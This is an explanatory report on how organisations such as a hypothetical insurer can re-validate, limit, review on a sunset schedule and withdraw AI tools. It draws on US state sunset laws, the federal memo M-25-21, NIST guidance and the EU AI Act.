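Vendors often refuse to reveal how their models work. This limits what customers can learn about why a model fails, but they can still find out how often it does. Wong and colleagues found the weaknesses in the Epic model by comparing its scores with patients' records. The Federal Reserve accepts that banks may never see a vendor's code or data, but says sound practice includes monitoring the model and comparing its outputs with outcomes.

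A customer needs some cooperation from the vendor to re-validate a tool. A vendor that changes its model without notice can invalidate last month's test, so the insurer's contract should require notice of new versions and let the insurer keep using the old version while it tests the new one. The insurer should also avoid sharing the insurance claims it uses for testing with the vendor, because if the vendor used them to improve the assistant, a better result on those claims might not carry over to others.

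The strongest objection to an annual cycle is that AI tools change too quickly. If a vendor releases a new version every month and a full test takes six weeks, the results will always describe a version the insurer no longer uses.

Comparing two versions can be much faster, and part of the comparison can be done without knowing the right answers. Suppose the insurer runs the old and new versions on the same 1,000 claims and they agree on 970. On those 970, both are right or both are wrong, so their error rates across all 1,000 claims can differ by at most 3 percentage points. Staff then read only the 30 claims on which the versions disagree. If the new version is right on 20 of these and the old one on 10, the new version made 10 fewer mistakes on the 1,000 claims.

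Comparing the two versions doesn't show how many mistakes they share, so the insurer still needs an occasional full test. It should also look at the disagreements by type of claim. Thirty disagreements in 1,000 claims would be reassuring if spread evenly, but alarming if they included 15 of the sample's 20 injury claims.

### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

Re-validation usually ends in a decision that holds until the next test. Dixon proposes instead that an organisation keep changing how much authority it gives an AI tool as evidence comes in. The organisation needs a second recommendation from a process it has already validated independently, such as an older model. It then combines the two:

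final decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The weight α measures the tool's authority. At 0, the organisation ignores the tool, and at 1 it follows the tool completely. Suppose an insurer's AI tool recommends paying £10,000 on a claim and its older model recommends £8,000. If α is 0.75, the insurer pays £9,500.

To set α, the organisation first estimates current conditions and updates that estimate by Bayes' rule. Suppose the insurer begins a week 80 per cent sure that claims are normal and 20 per cent sure that a wave of fraud has begun. It then receives evidence with a likelihood of 0.3 under normal conditions and 0.7 under a fraud wave. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for normal conditions and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for fraud. The insurer is now 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63 per cent, sure that conditions are normal.

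Dixon's *Belief-at-Risk* measure combines how uncertain the organisation is, how sharply its beliefs have just changed, and how damaging the possible conditions would be. In this example, all three have probably risen. The organisation then weighs the expected benefit of following the AI against this risk and the drawbacks of departing from its validated process.

A simplified version shows how the balance works. Let *G* be the expected gain from following the AI completely, *B* the penalty for doing so under uncertainty, and *D* the penalty for departing completely from the reference. If the gain rises in proportion to α, and one ignores Dixon's other costs, the organisation maximises:

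α*G* − α*B* − α²*D*

The last term contains α² because Dixon penalises the square of the distance from the reference. The best weight is then:

α = (*G* − *B*) ÷ 2*D*, kept between 0 and 1

With *G* = 10, *B* = 4 and *D* = 4, the weight is 0.75. If signs of fraud raise *B* to 8, the weight falls to 0.25 and the insurer pays £8,500 on the same claim. If *B* reaches 10, the AI has no authority until conditions become clearer. A larger disagreement between the two recommendations also raises *D*, so the tool has less authority when it proposes something unusual.

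Dixon tested the full method in simulations against five simpler policies, including fixed delegation and one modelled on SR 11-7. The full method did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but a simpler rule that moved quickly back towards the reference did better when the AI was persistently poor.

Dixon scored every policy on the objective that the proposed method was built to maximise, so these results are less impressive than they seem. Dixon also replayed historical market data, where the method remained competitive on investment performance. Investors learn within days whether a forecast was right, but the insurer may wait months for an appeal or never learn that it paid a false claim.

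The method also depends on resources that organisations tend to give up once they trust a tool. The insurer may have retired its older model, and handlers who no longer assess claims themselves can't supply the reference recommendation. The insurer would also still need staff to check claims, to provide new evidence about the assistant's reliability. And many decisions can't be averaged, because the claim must be either approved or refused. For those, the insurer could vary the share of claims that handlers may accept without reading the file.

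A simpler rule would keep much of the benefit. If the monthly checks found three or more errors in 50 claims, handlers would have to read every file of that type, starting the next morning. They could accept the assistant's answers again only after it had passed a full test. It makes sense to require less evidence to withdraw the assistant's authority than to restore it, because reading too many files for a few weeks takes the insurer some time, while wrongly restoring that authority could lose claimants money.

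## Sunset reviews and the withdrawal of AI tools

In a sunset review, an organisation decides whether it should still use an AI tool. Approval ends on a fixed date unless someone makes the case for renewal. Re-validation tests whether the tool still works, so an insurer's claims assistant could pass every year without the insurer ever asking whether it still needs the assistant.

Suppose the hypothetical insurer's assistant is still right on 95 per cent of claims, the standard it had to meet. Meanwhile, a cheaper new tool is right on 98 per cent, and the insurer has simplified its household policies so much that a short checklist settles half the claims. The assistant would pass re-validation, but the insurer might have no good reason to keep it.

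A tool's approval is often a default too, and it continues until somebody objects. Under a sunset rule, the person who wants to keep the tool has to give reasons for renewing it.

### Sunset laws in American states

Sunset reviews come from American state government. Colorado passed the first sunset law in 1976, and 35 states had one by 1982, according to *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982), a report for the campaign group Common Cause. The group's founder, John Gardner, had proposed ten principles for such laws. These included ending a programme on a set date unless lawmakers recreate it, reviewing related programmes together, guarding against arbitrary endings, and providing for displaced staff. The end date was meant to force an evaluation, because legislators generally prefer making new laws to improving old ones.

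Texas adopted its sunset law in 1977. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) explains that an agency closes on its sunset date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years. The agency first evaluates itself. The commission's staff then investigate, take confidential comments from the public and publish recommendations. The commission's members, ten legislators and two members of the public, hold a hearing and vote on what to propose to the legislature, which makes the decision. An agency that the legislature does not continue may have up to a year to wind down. Reviewers start by asking whether the state still needs the agency, and their criteria now include how the agency oversees its use of AI.

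In 2025 the Texas legislature let the state's Lottery Commission expire but kept the lottery, moving it to another department with a new expiry date in 2029. An insurer could similarly retire its AI assistant and buy another product to do the same job, so a review should consider the task as well as the tool.

### How often reviews end something

| Reviews | Number | Share that ended the agency, board or law |
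|---|---|---|
| States with sunset laws, 1976–81 | Nearly 1,500 | Almost 20% |
| Eleven states, mostly 2005–14 | 505 | 21% |
| The same states without Ohio | 231 | 11% |
| Texas since 1977 | 603 | About 7%, plus 9% merged |

The first row comes from Stephens, the middle rows from Baugus and Bose's *Sunset Legislation in the States* (2015), and the last from the Texas commission's own count of 42 abolitions and 54 mergers. Ohio makes such a difference because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees, which are easier to close.

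*Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* concludes that legislators rubber-stamped the extension of most sunset legislation as soon as it expired. The table is compatible with that, but a high renewal rate, like a low override rate, is ambiguous. It could mean that most agencies deserved to continue or that nobody examined them carefully. Stephens reports that legislatures modified about one agency in three and recreated fewer than half with little or no change, so many of the early reviews did more than extend an agency's expiry date.

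Researchers disagree about the wider effects of sunset laws. Baugus and Bose describe a study by Jonathan Waller that found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without them. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, which compares all fifty states, suggests that sunset provisions are the most effective way to reduce the amount of state regulation. Both findings could be true, since reducing regulation doesn't necessarily reduce spending.

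In the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, the economist Ryan Quandt summarises his research with Tanner Jones, which produced a much larger estimate. It associates sunset laws with a 27 per cent rise in economic output per person within ten years. An effect that large is hard to believe when the typical state in Stephens's survey reviewed ten agencies a year, and the estimate shrinks when the researchers leave out poorly matched states. Quandt's explanation of why the gains fade is more useful. The first reviews clear a backlog of low-value agencies, and the remaining agencies learn how to survive a review. Expiry dates also become symbolic if nobody believes that anything will expire.

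The states' practical complaints about sunset reviews also apply to reviews of AI tools. A review took a median of 500 staff hours, and almost half the states lacked good information on how well agencies performed. A third of respondents heard only from licensed professionals, who had an interest in the outcome. If the insurer asked for comments on its assistant, it would probably hear from the vendor and the managers who had promised savings. It would have to seek out people whose claims the assistant had wrongly refused.

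### The American rule for high-impact AI

The US government has a rule on withdrawing AI tools, although it isn't a sunset law. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, sets out how federal agencies should manage the AI they use. Vought issued it as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president.

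The strictest duties cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, including their access to jobs, credit and insurance. Agencies must test such a tool before deployment, monitor it, train its operators, and give people a way to appeal where appropriate. They must also assess its expected benefit over their existing process. Someone who did not help develop the tool reviews that assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

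If a high-impact tool performs inadequately, the agency must have a plan to discontinue it until the problem is fixed. If the agency can't adequately reduce the risks, it must stop using the tool. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed these practices or to safely discontinue the tools that did not comply.

An agency therefore has to withdraw a tool only if someone finds that it breaks the rules. A tool that complies but no longer serves much purpose can stay in use indefinitely. The memorandum does put time limits on exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular tool, but must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. Pilot projects are exempt from the full requirements only if they are limited in scale and duration.

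### What agencies did at the deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply, and not all replied. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs said that its 90 deployed high-impact uses complied and that it had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The State Department retired one tool that had been in a pilot.

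Other agencies instead reclassified tools as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records management system, and the Department of Energy did it with two versions of Microsoft's Copilot. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update. The deadline evidently prompted some withdrawals, but it also gave agencies a reason to reclassify tools. Some of the reclassifications may have been correct, since an assistant that drafts routine documents needn't affect anyone's rights.

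M-25-21 was still the governing policy in autumn 2026, but agencies were disputing its scope. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OPM argues that the AI's output is not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting it.

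That is reasonable if officials review the cases independently, but Polish job-centre clerks could also change the profiles a computer assigned, and they hardly ever did. An agency could test OPM's assumption by hiding the AI's evaluation of some applicants from the officials reviewing them.

Some agencies don't know which of their tools the rule covers. The Small Business Administration had listed no high-impact uses, and in September 2026 its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general thought a pilot that could flag pandemic loans as fraudulent should count as high-impact, but the agency's managers disagreed.

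The Department of Homeland Security's new directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on particular uses. According to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026), one critic objects that these waivers have no expiry date. Waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so the annual certification in M-25-21 should still apply when the officer waives that policy's requirements for high-impact AI.

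### Expiry dates in AI rules

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers withdrawal in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023. Organisations that follow it have procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely, and make someone responsible for disengaging or deactivating a system whose results don't fit its intended use. NIST's accompanying playbook suggests planning for other systems that depend on the tool, records that investigators may need, and the move to a replacement. This advice on how to withdraw a tool is sensible, but it doesn't set a date for deciding whether to withdraw one.

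Other AI rules contain expiry dates, though not always for tools. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum on buying language models, expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The council of chief AI officers that M-25-21 created ends after five years on similar terms. An agency's policy and its committee could therefore both expire while the tool they oversee remains in use.

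The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring sunset reviews. Some high-risk systems need a certificate from an outside assessor. The certificate lasts at most four or five years and can be extended only after a reassessment. But companies that build recruitment or credit-scoring systems generally assess their own products, so they have no certificate to renew. The reassessment also covers only whether a product meets the Act's requirements, not whether a particular employer still needs it.

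France set an expiry date for one use of AI. Its 2023 law for the Paris Olympics allowed AI to scan security video for events such as crowd surges, as an experiment until 31 March 2025. Parliament voted to extend the experiment, but the Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April 2025 because lawmakers had attached it to a bill on a different subject. The government then asked again for an extension in its bill for the 2030 Winter Games. The expiry date made the government keep returning to parliament for permission, though it didn't settle whether France should use the technology.

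### Running a sunset review

The insurer should set the expiry date when it first approves the assistant, before anyone depends on it. Two years might suit a tool that influences refusals. The date also has to fit the contract. If the contract renews automatically on 1 January 2028 unless the insurer gives 90 days' notice, the insurer must give notice by 3 October 2027. If the trial takes two months and the decision takes one, the review must start by early July.

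One named manager then has to apply for renewal. Somebody else should decide whether to grant it, preferably a person whose budget doesn't depend on the savings from the assistant. If the manager has left and nobody applies, the approval lapses, and the insurer learns that nobody was responsible for the tool.

The application should include the latest re-validation results, a list of everything staff now use the assistant for, and its full cost, including staff time spent checking its output. It should also compare the assistant with the best alternatives, such as a newer tool, a simple rule or handlers working without it.

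### A trial period without the tool

Old figures can't show how well handlers would do without the assistant today, because their skills and the claims may both have changed. The insurer can find out by taking the assistant away for a while.

In the simplest design, software picks 500 of the month's 10,000 claims at random and hides the assistant for them. If handlers take an average of ten minutes on each instead of three, the trial takes about 58 extra hours. Experienced checkers then review 200 claims from the trial and 200 ordinary ones without knowing which are which.

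Suppose they find 40 mistakes in the trial group and 10 in the other. The difference of 15 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 21 points, is a strong argument for renewal. But if the true error rates were 6 and 5 per cent, the insurer would need to check about 8,000 claims in each group to detect the difference reliably. It would do better to accept that the rates are close and decide on cost and the seriousness of the mistakes.

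Hiding the assistant on scattered claims shows what it adds, but not whether a department could manage without it. To test that, the insurer would need to have one team work without the assistant for several weeks. The supervisors who use its refusals to choose fraud investigations would soon notice that the refusals were missing, and the insurer would discover a dependency that may not be documented.

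Handlers will probably do badly in the first week without the assistant because they are out of practice. If their error rate falls from 25 to 12 per cent by the fourth week, the first figure mostly reflected lost skill, and judging the assistant by it would overstate the assistant's value. Handlers may also take extra care because they know about the trial.

Some tools are too important to remove as a test. A hospital shouldn't withhold cancer-detection software from patients to see what its radiologists miss. It could instead ask radiologists to record their own reading first, then show them the software's result before anyone acts on the reading.

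### Renew, narrow, replace or retire

Baugus and Bose list four possible results of a state review: renewal without changes, renewal with changes, consolidation and termination. The insurer's choices are similar:

| Decision | When it makes sense | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | The assistant beats the alternatives on all its current uses | The insurer sets a new expiry date |
| Narrow | It beats them on routine claims but not on injury claims | Handlers decide injury claims without it |
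| Replace | Another tool does the same job better | Both run on the same claims before the switch |
| Retire | A checklist or handlers alone do as well overall | The insurer winds the assistant down and keeps its records |

The decision-maker should write down the reasons for the decision, including what evidence would have changed it. Otherwise, the next reviewers can easily copy the last review.

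### Why withdrawal is hard

By the time the insurer wants to withdraw the assistant, it may no longer have enough people to do the work without it. With the assistant, 10,000 claims a month at three minutes each take 500 hours, or about four handlers working 140 hours each. Without it, they take ten minutes each, or about 1,667 hours, which requires twelve handlers. If the insurer has cut the team from twelve to four, it can't switch the assistant off at short notice, whatever the review concludes. The remaining handlers may also have lost some of their skill, as happened at the accounting company that stopped using its software.

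Public bodies face the same difficulty. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports the view in the title from an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture. An agency with too few people to check an AI tool's work would probably struggle even more to do that work without the tool.

Narrowing a tool's use is often easier than withdrawing it. If the review finds fault only with the tool's work on injury claims, which make up 2 per cent of the total, handlers need about 33 hours a month to decide all 200 themselves. Even the smaller team could probably manage that.

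An assistant is also harder to withdraw when other systems and teams depend on it. The insurer's payment software may be built to read answers in the assistant's format, and its fraud team may rely on the assistant's scores. A vendor contract can make withdrawal harder still if it gives the insurer no right to take its records when it leaves. M-25-21 recommends that agencies consider contract terms that prevent lock-in and keep sufficient rights to their data. Both are much easier to negotiate before signing.

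Managers may also resist withdrawing a tool because it can look like admitting a mistake. A fixed review date makes withdrawal a little easier, because the insurer has to review the assistant then anyway.

### When a vendor retires the model

Sometimes the vendor withdraws a tool before the organisation decides to. Many AI products run on a language model from another company, which retires old models as it releases new ones. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice.

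If a full test takes the insurer six weeks, 60 days leaves less than three weeks to fix problems or find an alternative. The easiest course is to accept the vendor's suggested replacement, and the insurer may treat the switch as a software update that needs no decision.

A model's retirement is still a good occasion for a sunset review, since the insurer has to do some of the testing anyway. But it can't replace an expiry date. The vendor chooses the timing to suit its own business, and a tool nobody needs could run for years on a model the vendor keeps available.

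### The objection that good tools will lapse

Expiry dates can do harm when a tool works well. In the Swedish screening trial, AI allowed a single radiologist to read most mammograms. If a hospital's approval for such software lapsed because a committee postponed its meeting, the hospital would need a second radiologist for those images, and women might wait longer for results. Managers may also be reluctant to train staff on a tool that could be withdrawn in two years.

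State sunset laws deal with accidental lapses by separating when approval ends from when operations end. The *Guide to sunset reviews* from JLARC, Washington State's legislative auditors, explains that a review considers the possible effects of ending a programme, and that if the legislature doesn't act, the programme ends and the underlying laws are repealed a year later.

The insurer could do something similar. On the expiry date, the pre-filled answers would disappear and the assistant would become optional advice again, with no new uses allowed. The insurer would switch it off three months later unless someone had renewed it by then. It could allow a short extension, but only if someone other than the manager who missed the deadline approved it. If a tool is doing serious harm, the organisation should switch it off without waiting for the expiry date or allowing a grace period.

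The stronger form of the objection is that reviews waste effort, since most end in renewal. Legal scholars who favour expiry dates tend to recommend them selectively. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that temporary laws should be the rule only in certain well-specified policy areas. Manns (2025), in *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, would limit periodic reviews to economically significant regulations and try them in a pilot study first.

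The same selectiveness makes sense for AI tools. Suppose a review costs the insurer £20,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a better arrangement, roughly the rate at which the states outside Ohio closed what they reviewed. The review pays for itself if the better arrangement would be worth more than £200,000 before the next expiry date. A better arrangement could easily be worth that much for an assistant that influences 10,000 claims a month, but almost certainly not for a program that sorts incoming letters into folders.
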